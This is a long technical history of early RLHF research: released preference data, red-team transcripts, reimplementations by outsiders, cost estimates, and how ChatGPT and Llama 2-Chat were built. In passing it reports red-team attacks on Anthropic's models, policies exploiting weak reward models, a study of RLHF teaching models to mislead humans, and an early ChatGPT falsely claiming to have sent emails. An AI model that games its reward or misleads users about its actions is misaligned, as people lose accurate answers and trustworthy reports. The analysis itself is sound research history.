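Anthropic published the helpful comparisons with the April paper and added the harmless ones later. The paper's counts add up to 162,000 comparisons, but they probably cover only the training data. The released test set has 8,552 comparisons, and the researchers kept about 5% of their data for testing, which implies a total of roughly 171,000.

Bai and colleagues argue for releasing their data in a section on alignment data as a public good. Their work had benefited from OpenAI's summarization comparisons, and they thought others should be able to check results like theirs. They accept that language models can be used for harm, the closest they come to giving a reason for withholding the weights, but write that "it seems that no such argument can be made for alignment data".

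A few paragraphs later, the paper gives a reason to keep the harmless comparisons secret. Anyone who can train a model to be harmless can train a harmful one by reversing the sign of the reward, as OpenAI did by accident in 2019, and the comparisons make this easier. This is still a weak reason for secrecy, since an attacker would need a capable base model and could get harmful text out of it more easily without this training.

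They also criticize companies that train on users' data and then cite privacy as a reason not to share it. They propose keeping alignment data separate from commercial data and worry about safety becoming part of a company's "commercial moats". Anthropic could take this position more easily than OpenAI because Anthropic's conversations came from paid labelers, while OpenAI's prompts came mostly from customers.

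Anthropic's comparisons were more useful to a team building a chatbot than the earlier releases. OpenAI's summarization data covers a single task, and its WebGPT data consists of separate questions with cited answers. Anthropic's data includes follow-up questions, corrections and changes of subject. A 52-billion-parameter model wrote nearly all the replies. The data has little about programming, because nobody had asked the labelers to test that.

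Each record in the released data contains two texts, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It doesn't identify the labeler, so outsiders can't remove an unreliable person's work or measure how much labelers differed. It also leaves out how strongly the labeler preferred the chosen reply. The helpful data is divided into three groups by type of model, but it doesn't show which version of a model wrote a particular reply. Anthropic used no written demonstrations, so it had none to release, but a rival could have distilled the published prompt into its own base model instead.

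Outsiders could check a reward model trained on this data against about 200 test comparisons that Askell and colleagues had published, covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anthropic's reward model chose the better reply in 86% of them, and Google researchers had reported an average human score of 75%. Checking a finished assistant was harder, because Anthropic's main results depended on its own labelers and on models that nobody else could use.

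### The red-team transcripts

Later in 2022, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. The harmless comparisons had come from the same project. The researchers wanted to know which kinds of model were hardest to provoke, so they tested four kinds at three sizes:

| Type of model | 2.7B | 13B | 52B |
|---|---|---|---|
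| Base model with one example conversation | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Base model with the full assistant prompt | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Best-of-16 | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The 17,739 entry is so large because those attacks supplied the training data for the harmlessness scores. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other model types showed no clear trend. The best-of-16 models were the hardest to attack at every size, but largely because they avoided answering. Labelers found the models with the full prompt about as easy to attack as those with one example. The full prompt had looked effective in the 2021 tests, but those used fixed questions. A rival relying on a prompt for safety would have learned from this that it needed people to attack the model.

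The paper describes the collection process in more detail than the April paper does. It shows the interface and the instructions, which were to make the AI "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and to stay on one topic per attack, with no definition of "harmful". Of the 324 people who took part, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. At that rate, all 38,961 attacks would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000, which a company that could afford to train a large language model could easily have paid to collect its own.

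About 50 people carried out some 80% of the attacks. The transcripts therefore mostly show what a small group thought to try, and a model that resisted all of these attacks might still have failed when millions of users tried others.

### How reliable the labels are

Anthropic's researchers agreed with its labelers about which reply was better only about 63% of the time, in a sample of about 320 comparisons. OpenAI's researchers had agreed with their labelers 74% of the time for WebGPT and up to 77% for summaries. If every comparison had a right answer, and Anthropic's two groups made mistakes independently and at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each group was right about 75% of the time.

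The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did, even though it had learned only from labelers. A reward model trained on many people's choices can average out some of their individual mistakes, so noisy labels were still useful to a team with enough comparisons. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the sample was unusually difficult.

Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most labelers make. The researchers hadn't expected labelers to check facts, and labelers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, a user asks how US presidential elections work, and the reward model scored a detailed explanation that wrongly put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538) much higher than an admission of not knowing. A chatbot trained on this data could learn to sound well informed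 instead of being accurate.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an automatic method for finding potentially wrong labels, which flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, confirmed 191 errors. Flagged examples were mislabeled 31.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for examples picked at random. The random-sample rate is more relevant to someone who trains on the whole dataset, and it suggests that nearly one label in five could be wrong.

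That estimate depends heavily on the judge. When the auditors also used Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, at least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. Any two of the models agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its labelers. The auditors found that the models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. Some of the apparent errors are probably disagreements about what makes a good reply, a judgment Anthropic had deliberately left to its labelers.

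## Attempts from 2018 to 2024 to rebuild the language results

Rahtz's 2018 reimplementation dealt with Atari games. Outsiders applying RLHF to language had more to start from, because OpenAI released its GPT-2 training code in September 2019. Before ChatGPT, they mostly used that code or its algorithm for their own tasks. The close checks against OpenAI's results came in 2023 and 2024, when Huang and colleagues reimplemented the 2019 and 2020 systems and listed what the papers had left out.

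### Irish folk tunes on two graphics cards

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, began using the 2019 code within about two months of its release. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* (Branwen, 2020) describes his three months of trying to improve computer-generated folk tunes. He had already fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on tunes in ABC notation, a plain-text format for melodies. Such models tend to get stuck repeating themselves, and he hoped RLHF would fix the repetition.

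The release gave Branwen the training code and a file format for comparisons, but the code needed several patches. It called the wrong version of Python, saved its models to OpenAI's own storage account, and failed on a single processor, although one was enough according to the README. OpenAI had used eight V100 processors. Branwen had two consumer graphics cards, so he cut the PPO batch from 512 samples to 18.

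The bug that frustrated Branwen most came from a rule meant for English prose, which gave a fixed reward of −1 to continuations without a period in the right place. Most ABC tunes contain no periods, so every tune scored −1 and the policy had nothing to learn from. Branwen had read about the rule in the paper but didn't see what it meant for music until he looked into why training was failing.

The release included no labeling software, so he wrote a script that played about ten seconds of each of two tunes and recorded which he preferred. He logged 7,429 comparisons, a slight overcount because he entered each tie twice. The work took more than 40 hours, and he could manage only about an hour at a time.

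PPO training kept collapsing, and the model usually ended up repeating one note to the end of the tune. Branwen had loosened the KL penalty by raising its target from 6 nats to 25, but training still collapsed after he tightened it again. He then stopped a run shortly before he expected it to collapse and did a blind comparison of its tunes with the starting model's. He preferred the RLHF tunes in 93 of 210 pairs, or 44% (he gives 46%), which is consistent with no difference given so few pairs.

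He suspected that he had too few comparisons. Another likely cause is that he compared unrelated tunes, whereas OpenAI's labelers compared continuations of the same passage. Two continuations of one passage differ in fewer ways, so the reward model can learn more from each judgment. The tiny batch size may also have hurt the results. Later work on a larger RLHF library found that batches of at least 128 samples made training much more stable.

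The script printed in his account also has a bug that he doesn't mention. It was supposed to record a tie when both tunes in a pair were broken, but it checked the first tune alone before reaching that case, so it always recorded a win for the second. The tunes were in random order, so this would have made the labels noisier without favoring any kind of tune. Automatic judgments involving broken tunes made up about 71% of his 25,508 comparisons, and he worried that the reward model had learned to spot syntax errors instead of good music.

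Branwen's failure shows how much a user could get wrong, even with working code, without experience of what a normal training run looked like. It is only weak evidence of gaps in the paper, because he was running OpenAI's own code.

### TRL copied the algorithm and replaced the labelers

In 2020 Leandro von Werra released TRL, a library that rewrote OpenAI's method in PyTorch, a more widely used alternative to TensorFlow. Its first documentation, *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*, describes the PPO code as largely following the 2019 paper and its code. The library worked only with GPT-2.

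The main example trained GPT-2 to complete movie reviews positively. A sentiment classifier trained on movie reviews supplied the reward, so the example needed neither labelers nor OpenAI's released comparisons. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* reports that training took about two hours on one P6000 graphics card, with 256 reviews generated at each step. The rewards rose steadily. A controller like OpenAI's adjusted β to keep the policy's KL divergence near a target.

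TRL therefore reproduced the reinforcement learning stage at a price almost anyone could afford. It didn't test whether an outsider could collect good comparisons or train a reliable reward model from them. Even on this easy task, PPO learned to exploit some of the rules that Hugging Face's software used when generating text, and plots of word probabilities helped to track this down. Such rules can change which text the policy produces without changing the probabilities that go into the KL penalty, so the penalty measures the wrong distance.

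### Two libraries in the last months before ChatGPT

In October 2022, Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues released a library called RL4LMs with their paper *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. They wrote that a lack of open benchmarks and code had "heavily hindered" progress. They took the adjustable KL penalty from the 2019 work. The rest came from existing open-source packages and from their own variation on PPO, which stops the policy from choosing very unlikely words during training. At each position, an older copy of the policy determines the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, and the policy may use only those words.

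Sifa and colleagues tested the library on seven tasks, including translation and summarizing news, mostly using automatic measures such as word overlap as the reward. A 220-million-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning and their version of PPO beat a 3-billion-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. This was encouraging for small teams, but it didn't reproduce any of OpenAI's results. They say they couldn't compare their work with InstructGPT because its data wasn't public. They could have compared it with OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts, since OpenAI's judgments of those summaries had been public for two years.

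The other library, trlX, came closer. Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to 3 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT. Its developer, CarperAI, was inspired by TRL but designed trlX for much larger models. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) later used the library to rebuild OpenAI's Reddit summarizer and Anthropic's helpful assistant from the released comparisons. They call these the first known open-source replications of such models.

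Havrilla and colleagues found that people preferred the PPO model's summaries to those of a supervised model of the same size more than 70% of the time, at both 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. People preferred the PPO model for helpfulness at least 60% of the time at every size from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. Havrilla and colleagues describe these rates as comparable to those in the original papers. But for summaries, their chart gives OpenAI's win rate against human-written summaries and their own win rates against their supervised models. The results show that the method worked with public data, but not that the summaries were as good as OpenAI's.

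The helpfulness work also couldn't have been finished in quite this form before ChatGPT, because some of its PPO prompts came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released only in late November 2022. For the human evaluation, the researchers adapted their definitions of correct and harmful answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions, so at least one part of the InstructGPT release was useful to outsiders.

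Havrilla and colleagues also looked into a disagreement between the original papers. OpenAI had found that RLHF damaged GPT-3's scores on standard tests, while Anthropic had found small gains for its larger models. Anthropic used no supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, so the researchers tried PPO with and without it. These are scores for their 20-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Choosing what happens next (HellaSwag) | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
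|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 25.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.2% | 4.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 46.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO alone | 54.8% | 22.7% |

They conclude that supervised fine-tuning causes most of the damage. That fits their own models, but in InstructGPT PPO did harm too, since OpenAI's PPO model did much worse than its supervised model on questions about a passage. Skipping supervised fine-tuning also limits PPO, which on its own could raise the reward only for the 6-billion and 20-billion-parameter models.

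### Matching the 2019 learning curves

In October 2023, Huang and two co-authors set out to copy the 2019 system exactly. One of them was von Werra, who had written TRL three years earlier. They first got OpenAI's old code running and recorded its learning curves, which show how the reward and other quantities change during training. Then they wrote new code in PyTorch and adjusted it until the curves matched.

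The researchers checked their reimplementation against a rerun of OpenAI's program, which is a much more precise test than comparing a new model with a published score. They also saved the prompts, outputs and rewards from OpenAI's program and fed them into their own, so any disagreement between the two programs had to come from the code.

The curves for the cheerful and vivid continuations were nearly identical, which shows that the new program behaves like the old one. The match doesn't confirm that people would prefer the output, because nobody repeated the human evaluations.

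The old code needed eight 32-gigabyte V100s partly because it couldn't process a large batch in smaller pieces. It ran out of memory on one V100 and even on eight with 16 gigabytes each. Amazon was the only cloud company offering a suitable machine. Branwen had avoided the problem by shrinking the batch, but that isn't an option for someone who wants to match published curves.

The researchers had less success with summaries. One run took almost four days at $31.212 an hour:

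4 days × 24 hours × $31.212 = $2,996

Repeating it with four random seeds would have cost about $12,000. Much of that money would have been wasted, because the processors were busy only about 30% of the time.

In the researchers' single run, the reward went up, but the policy overfitted in some other way instead of becoming the selective copier that Ziegler and colleagues had described. Possible explanations include the data, since the researchers had replaced OpenAI's missing data for at least part of the work, and the public code, which can't collect new labels during training. One run isn't enough to distinguish these causes from chance, and the researchers gave up on the task because training was slow and brittle.

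### Details found in the code

The 2019 code rescales rewards before each PPO update, a step that Huang and colleagues call reward whitening. It subtracts the average reward in the batch, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the average back:

new reward = (reward − average) / standard deviation + average

Whitening the rewards keeps the size of the updates steady even if the reward model's scores spread out or bunch together. But it has a side effect when outputs vary in length, because PPO assigns a reward to every token. If a summary has 30 tokens and scores 4, the last token gets a reward of 4 and the other 29 get 0, ignoring the KL penalty. The average is 0.13 and the standard deviation is 0.72. After whitening, the last token gets 5.52 and each of the others gets −0.05. Each additional token now adds a small negative reward, which encourages shorter summaries. The 2019 continuations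 had a fixed length, so the problem couldn't arise in the same way.

OpenAI's code sets the weights of the value model's final layer to zero, so the model at first predicts 0 for everything. With random weights, its first predictions would be arbitrary, and they would partly determine which words PPO made more or less likely. RL4LMs started with random weights and still trained successfully, so zero is probably safer but not required.

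The code also adjusts for the sampling temperature. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 makes likely words more likely. For example, if only two words are possible and their logits are 2 and 1, the first word has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.81 at 0.7, the setting in OpenAI's code.

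If a program samples words at a temperature of 0.7 but calculates their probabilities at a temperature of 1, PPO receives the wrong probability for almost every word. In an informal test without the temperature adjustment, Huang and colleagues saw the KL divergence rise too fast and the results get worse. This mistake is easy to make because generating text and calculating probabilities usually happen in different parts of a program.

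Even careful explanations of the method contain errors that working code would expose. The RL4LMs paper inverts the log ratio in its KL penalty, so the formula as written would reward a policy for moving away from its starting point. Huang and colleagues make a similar mistake in a worked example, adding β times the log ratio to the reward instead of subtracting it. Both teams presumably had the sign right in their code, or their policies would have ended up writing nonsense, but a reader who copied either explanation would have had a serious bug.

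### The same setting in two versions of Adam

One surprising discovery was that TensorFlow and PyTorch have different versions of Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a network's weights. Both let the user choose a small number, ε, that prevents division by almost zero, but they use it differently.

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient. Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up early in training to correct for this. Call the corrected averages m and v. With a learning rate α, the change to a weight at step t is

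PyTorch: α · m / (√v + ε)

TensorFlow: α · m / (√v + ε / √(1 − bᵗ))

where b is usually 0.999. At the first step, √(1 − b) is about 0.032, so TensorFlow's version of ε is in effect about 32 times as large. The difference shrinks to a factor of about 3 after 100 steps and 1.3 after 1,000.

This matters when gradients are small. If ε and the gradient are both 0.00001, the first step changes the weight by 0.5α in PyTorch and 0.03α in TensorFlow, a 16-fold difference. With the same ε and a gradient of 0.01, both steps are close to α.

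Huang and colleagues trained on identical data with OpenAI's code, with PyTorch's Adam, and with a PyTorch version of TensorFlow's formula. After two epochs they measured how far each policy had moved:

| Measure | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of tokens that PPO clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
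| Largest increase in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |

PyTorch's version moved the policy about six times as far, measured by KL. Larger early steps also increase the KL penalty in the next round, so the effect can build up.

Even if OpenAI had published the optimizer's name and all its settings, a programmer who entered them in PyTorch would still have got a different training run. Only a direct comparison with the old program revealed the cause. With the smallest GPT-2, final performance was about the same with either implementation of the optimizer. The difference was clearer for GPT-2 XL, the largest version, where the KL divergence in one run reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6. A team that tested its code only on a small model could therefore have missed the problem until it scaled up.

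### Rebuilding the Reddit summarizer

In 2024 a larger team led by Huang set out to rebuild OpenAI's 2020 summarization system, for which OpenAI had released comparisons and trained models but no training code. The team used Pythia, a family of open base models, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size from four random seeds and published the code, the models and the training records, including those of failed runs.

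The main result is that summary quality improved with model size, as it had for OpenAI. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. That figure can't be compared directly with the 61% and 70% that OpenAI got from human labelers. The two larger sizes also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, but they had at least twice as many parameters.

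The reward models offer a better comparison, since they learned from OpenAI's own human judgments:

| Size | Predicted the human choice | Agreed with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy at predicting human choices rose by about 2.2 percentage points for each doubling in model size. That is close to the figure of about 1.8 that OpenAI had reported, given that the two results came from different model families and different sets of test comparisons.

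### Filling the gaps by guesswork

The paper lists 25 numbered details, many of which the researchers had to find in OpenAI's public files. Several concern the end of a summary. The reward model's score is valid only at the end-of-text marker, so a summary has no valid score if the policy never writes the marker. In one example, the reward model's scores at earlier tokens were meaningless and mostly between −7 and −2.

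The 2020 paper doesn't explain how OpenAI handled this. Huang and colleagues noticed that summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended with the marker and had fewer than 48 tokens. They inferred that OpenAI had generated a fixed number of tokens, cut the text at the marker, and given −1 to any summary without one, as in 2019. They describe this as a suspicion, but their version worked, and they could hardly have arrived at it without a trained model to examine.

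Texts in a batch must be equally long, so programs add padding tokens to the shorter ones. Many people reuse the end marker for padding as a shortcut, which would have caused trouble at the same point. Training code normally ignores padding, so it would also ignore the real end markers, and the model would never learn to stop. The team avoided this by using a separate padding token.

The 2020 paper's formula for the reward model's initial weights may be correct, although Huang and colleagues call its missing square root a typo. The paper gives the distribution as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the width of the network, and the code has 1/√(d + 1). The second term in this notation is usually the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1) gives a variance of exactly 1/(d + 1). Huang and colleagues put the standard deviation second elsewhere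 in their own formulas, so the paper and the code probably describe the same distribution.

A reader who mistook the printed figure for a standard deviation would have started a network of width 2,048 with weights about 45 times too small, so the reward model's first scores would all have been close to zero. Training would probably have corrected this, at least partly, but Huang and colleagues don't report testing it.

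They tested reward whitening and found that it led the policies to write shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often, as the per-token penalty in the formula would predict. Among summaries of similar length, whitening made little difference. So whitening is optional for training a good summarizer, although it is essential for matching OpenAI's 2019 curves. Havrilla and colleagues, by contrast, found that dividing rewards by their standard deviation, without first subtracting the average, helped. They call the improvement significant in their main text but a small boost in their appendix.

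### The two runs that failed

The two 1-billion-parameter policies that ran words together, in strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", had KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty lowered their rewards by about 2.5 and 4.25 points, but the reward model scored the gibberish highly enough to offset this.

The weak reward model is the most likely cause. At this size, it agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time, which is surprisingly low for a model that predicted human choices 63% of the time. The other two runs at this model size used the same settings and didn't fail this way, so chance also played a part.

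Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had reported that their smaller policy ended 18 nats from its starting point. Anyone who knew that figure would have been suspicious of 50 or 85 nats before reading any summaries, even though the reward looked excellent. A paper can help people reproduce its results by describing what normal training looks like as well as which settings to use.

### A bug that changed a finding

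Most of the errors described so far made training fail or waste time. A 2025 dispute shows that errors in RLHF code can also produce results that look convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an ICLR 2025 paper, reported that ordinary RLHF made models better at persuading people but no more accurate. In one experiment, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers.

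Another team reran the published code, intending to build on it, and at first got the same result, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The team found that the program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, which usually removed the information needed to answer, so the policy could only guess. The reward model received none of the story and could only score an argument on whether it sounded good.

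The team then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they withheld the information again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell during training. Missing information explains much of the original result, though the newer model or the added reasoning also mattered. The team didn't repeat the experiments with human judges.

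The original researchers replied that cutting long texts is common in RLHF software and that real judges often can't check a whole document. That reasonably defends the experiment as a study of poorly informed judges, but the paper hadn't described these conditions, so readers could learn about them only from the code. Such checks may be getting easier. In 2026 a reader asked the AI model Claude Fable 5 to look for bugs in the same code, and it reported the shortened inputs along with possible errors in PPO that the reader hadn't confirmed.

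### Did the missing details decide anything?

Small errors ruined whole runs, and some left no obvious trace in the reward. The researchers who finally matched the 2019 curves were specialists, and they had to run OpenAI's program alongside their own. Still, the long lists of hidden details don't prove that nobody could have rebuilt these systems from the papers.

The results from trlX and the 2024 summarizer suggest otherwise. Havrilla and colleagues used their own PPO settings, and Huang and colleagues guessed at undocumented steps and used one learning rate throughout. Both teams' models still clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning. Only two of the twelve PPO runs in the 2024 work failed in the way described above. An outsider can build a good summarizer in many ways, and has to copy even the quirks of an old optimizer only to get identical learning curves.

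For these tasks, the omissions seem to have made reproduction slower and more expensive, but not impossible. However, both teams trained on OpenAI's human judgments, and Huang and colleagues could also study its released model, so neither result shows that the paper alone would have been enough. OpenAI released neither the comparisons nor the weights for InstructGPT, which makes the same omissions more serious for anyone rebuilding a chat assistant.

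The missing code may have delayed outsiders considerably. OpenAI published its summary comparisons in 2020, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, appeared in May 2021. Outsiders then had the data, a suitable base model and a detailed paper, but no public library for RLHF at that scale appeared until October 2022, about 17 months later. Sifa and colleagues blamed missing code for slow progress in the field. Weak demand is another possible reason, since few people outside the large laboratories were trying to train such models before ChatGPT made the method famous.

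## What a rival could have built from the papers in November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly nine months after the InstructGPT paper and eight weeks after trlX appeared. A developer trying to copy it that day could have downloaded a base model, training code and more than 160,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. Demonstrations and real users' prompts were much harder to get, and the open base models were weaker than OpenAI's.

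### What a developer could download

There were four main families of open base models:

| Family | Developer | Largest model | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | EleutherAI, a volunteer research group | 6B | Commercial use allowed |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | 20B | Commercial use allowed |
| OPT | Meta | 175B | Research only, largest model on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international research project | 176B | Commercial use allowed, with a list of banned uses |

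BLOOM and the largest OPT had about as many parameters as GPT-3, but parameter counts are a poor guide to quality. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a later open model and its chatbot, reprints scores on three sets of math word problems. GPT-3 scored 14.0%, 10.0% and 19.8%. GPT-J scored about half as much on each, and the 66-billion-parameter OPT did slightly worse than GPT-J, though it was eleven times as large. Arithmetic is a narrow test, but OpenAI had also moved past GPT-3 and built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a newer series whose weights it kept private. Customers could pay to fine-tune the original GPT-3 but not GPT-3.5, and the service offered no reinforcement learning.

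RLHF mostly changes how likely a model is to give answers it could already produce, so a copy built on a weaker open model would have been worse than ChatGPT at factual questions and coding. People might still have liked it, since labelers had preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The open model GPT-NeoX was about fifteen times the size of that InstructGPT.

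Public code could handle GPT-NeoX, since trlX later worked at that size. BLOOM would have needed much more engineering. Training a model with Adam typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, the gradients and Adam's running averages. A model with 175 billion parameters therefore needs 2.8 terabytes, which fills 35 A100 processors with 80 gigabytes each. The frozen copy, the reward model, the value model and the text being processed need additional memory.

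The developer could have reused the users' messages in Anthropic's comparisons as prompts or hired people to write new ones. Nobody had published chat demonstrations like OpenAI's, but Anthropic's 14 invented conversations were a partial substitute.

Anthropic's comparisons were the best public data for the reward model, but they covered replies from Anthropic's models. Meta's tests give some idea of how much this matters. A small reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, hadn't been trained on Meta's data. It picked the preferred reply in 67.7% of Anthropic's helpful comparisons but only 53.8% of Meta's, where guessing gets 50%. Meta's comparisons were hard even for Meta's own helpfulness model, which got 63.2%. Still, a developer who relied only on public comparisons risked training a chatbot with a reward model that could barely rank that chatbot's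 replies.

Evaluation became easier the day ChatGPT launched. ChatGPT was free to use, so a rival could send any prompt to both ChatGPT and its own chatbot and ask labelers which reply they preferred.

### The price of repeating InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues put their largest PPO run at 60 petaflop/s-days. An Nvidia A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the number format normally used for training. Suppose the software achieves 40% of that:

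60 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 5.2 × 10²¹ operations

5.2 × 10²¹ / (0.4 × 312 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 11,500 hours on one A100

Amazon's price for the eight V100s in Huang and colleagues' work came to $3.90 an hour each. For the A100, the V100's successor, $4 an hour is a reasonable round figure, though long contracts were cheaper.

The labelers' time is harder to estimate because OpenAI published neither hours nor pay. Assume that a demonstration takes 10 minutes, that rating and ranking four to nine answers takes 20, and that an hour costs $25 including the agency's fee:

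| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 175B | 940 A100-hours | $3,800 |
| One PPO run, 175B | 11,500 A100-hours | $46,000 |
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | $53,000 |
| Rankings | 33,207 | $277,000 |

The labeling adds up to about 13,200 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work for each of 40 contractors, which is plausible for a project that collected data for about a year. The cost would fall from $330,000 to about $100,000 if the work took half as long at $15 an hour, and rise to $1.3 million if it took twice as long at $50 an hour. These figures exclude the cost of screening labelers, discarding bad work and evaluating the finished model.

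On these assumptions, labeling costs about seven times as much as one successful PPO run. The gap is far wider for GPT-NeoX, because a PPO run on it would cost only about $5,000 if compute scales with the number of parameters.

But the first run rarely succeeds. Rahtz's total bill was many times the published price of one run. A team that needed five full-size runs, at half the assumed efficiency, would have paid $460,000 for them, more than for the labels. It could have reduced this cost by searching for settings on small models, as OpenAI did.

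Efficiency could also have been much worse than that. When Meta's engineers split a large model across many processors with a standard method, training was fast but generating text became about 20 times slower. They fixed this by gathering the weights on each machine before generation and freeing the memory afterward. If generation normally takes half of a run's time, a team that missed this fix would have needed about ten times as long, and a $46,000 run would have cost nearly $500,000.

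Salaries would probably have exceeded all of this, since ten engineers at $300,000 a year cost $3 million. Pretraining a new GPT-3 would have cost about $2.8 million at the same hourly rate, so a free base model mattered a lot. Ouyang and colleagues write that their data and compute, including experimental runs, cost "a fraction" of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-3. The estimates here are consistent with that.

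The balance between labels and compute has been similar in later years. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that data labeling cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. It compares the revenue of major labeling companies with the compute cost of training several leading models, so it probably leaves out many failed and experimental runs.

### How ChatGPT differed from InstructGPT

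OpenAI said in its announcement that it had changed how it collected data. Trainers wrote whole conversations as demonstrations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.

To collect comparisons, OpenAI had trainers chat with the model. It then picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. A rival could have followed this procedure, or Anthropic's, from the published descriptions.

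OpenAI also disclosed that it had repeated the process several times and that the base model had finished training in early 2022. It didn't give the size of the model, the number of conversations or rankings, the PPO settings, or the instructions to trainers. It also didn't say whether it had kept using the web text that protected InstructGPT's other abilities, or how it had taught the model to refuse requests. The researcher Longpre, explaining ChatGPT in a thread, relied mostly on the InstructGPT paper and could only guess that OpenAI had added some dialogue training.

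John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, described some of its history in a May 2024 interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. The project grew out of WebGPT, because people who ask questions want to ask follow-ups. His team worked on it for most of 2022 and let friends and family try it. The system included web browsing at first, but the model could already answer so much without it that the team emphasized browsing less.

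Chat also turned out to be easier to label. Schulman thought that completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" was a poorly defined task for both the labeler and the model, while people had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Neither the InstructGPT paper nor the announcement mentions this, though it is one of the more useful things OpenAI could have told a competitor. A rival that started with a chatbot would have benefited without knowing it.

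Early versions of the model claimed to have sent emails or ordered cars for the user. According to Schulman, about 30 examples explaining that the model couldn't do such things were enough to fix the problem, even for abilities the examples didn't cover. Writing those examples took very little work compared with having people use the model for months and notice what was wrong.

Patel asked whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. "Not exactly," Schulman replied, but someone who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 might have made something "decently close". One round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, because it's hard to train a model to imitate even very good answers. The outsider would have needed either reinforcement learning or several rounds in which people edited the model's own output. Schulman also thought a chat interface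 on OpenAI's latest instruction-following model would have come fairly close, though that model was less accurate about facts and its own limits. A company could have built that product in days, although it would have been reselling OpenAI's work.

### Llama 2-Chat, with more than a million comparisons

Meta published Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT. Meta had its own base model and so didn't face the largest obstacle, which makes Llama 2-Chat a test of what a rich company could do with the published RLHF methods.

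Meta took the reward model's loss from InstructGPT and the reinforcement learning scheme from the 2020 summarization paper. It ran PPO with the same settings as InstructGPT: batches of 512, minibatches of 64, a clipping limit of 0.2 and one pass over each batch. The InstructGPT paper omits the policy's learning rate, and Meta used 0.000001. Like Anthropic, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches.

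The public comparisons helped too. Meta's researchers trained their first reward models on data from Anthropic, OpenAI and others while they waited for their own. They later kept using the public data alongside their own because it did no apparent harm.

Meta's Llama 2 team found that its chatbot improved notably when it set aside millions of public demonstrations and used fewer, better ones from its own vendors. The team stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations. In a manual check of 180, the model's answers were often as good as the human ones, so the team moved more of its effort to collecting comparisons between answers. Thomas Scialom, who helped lead the work, later said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences, according to Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects.

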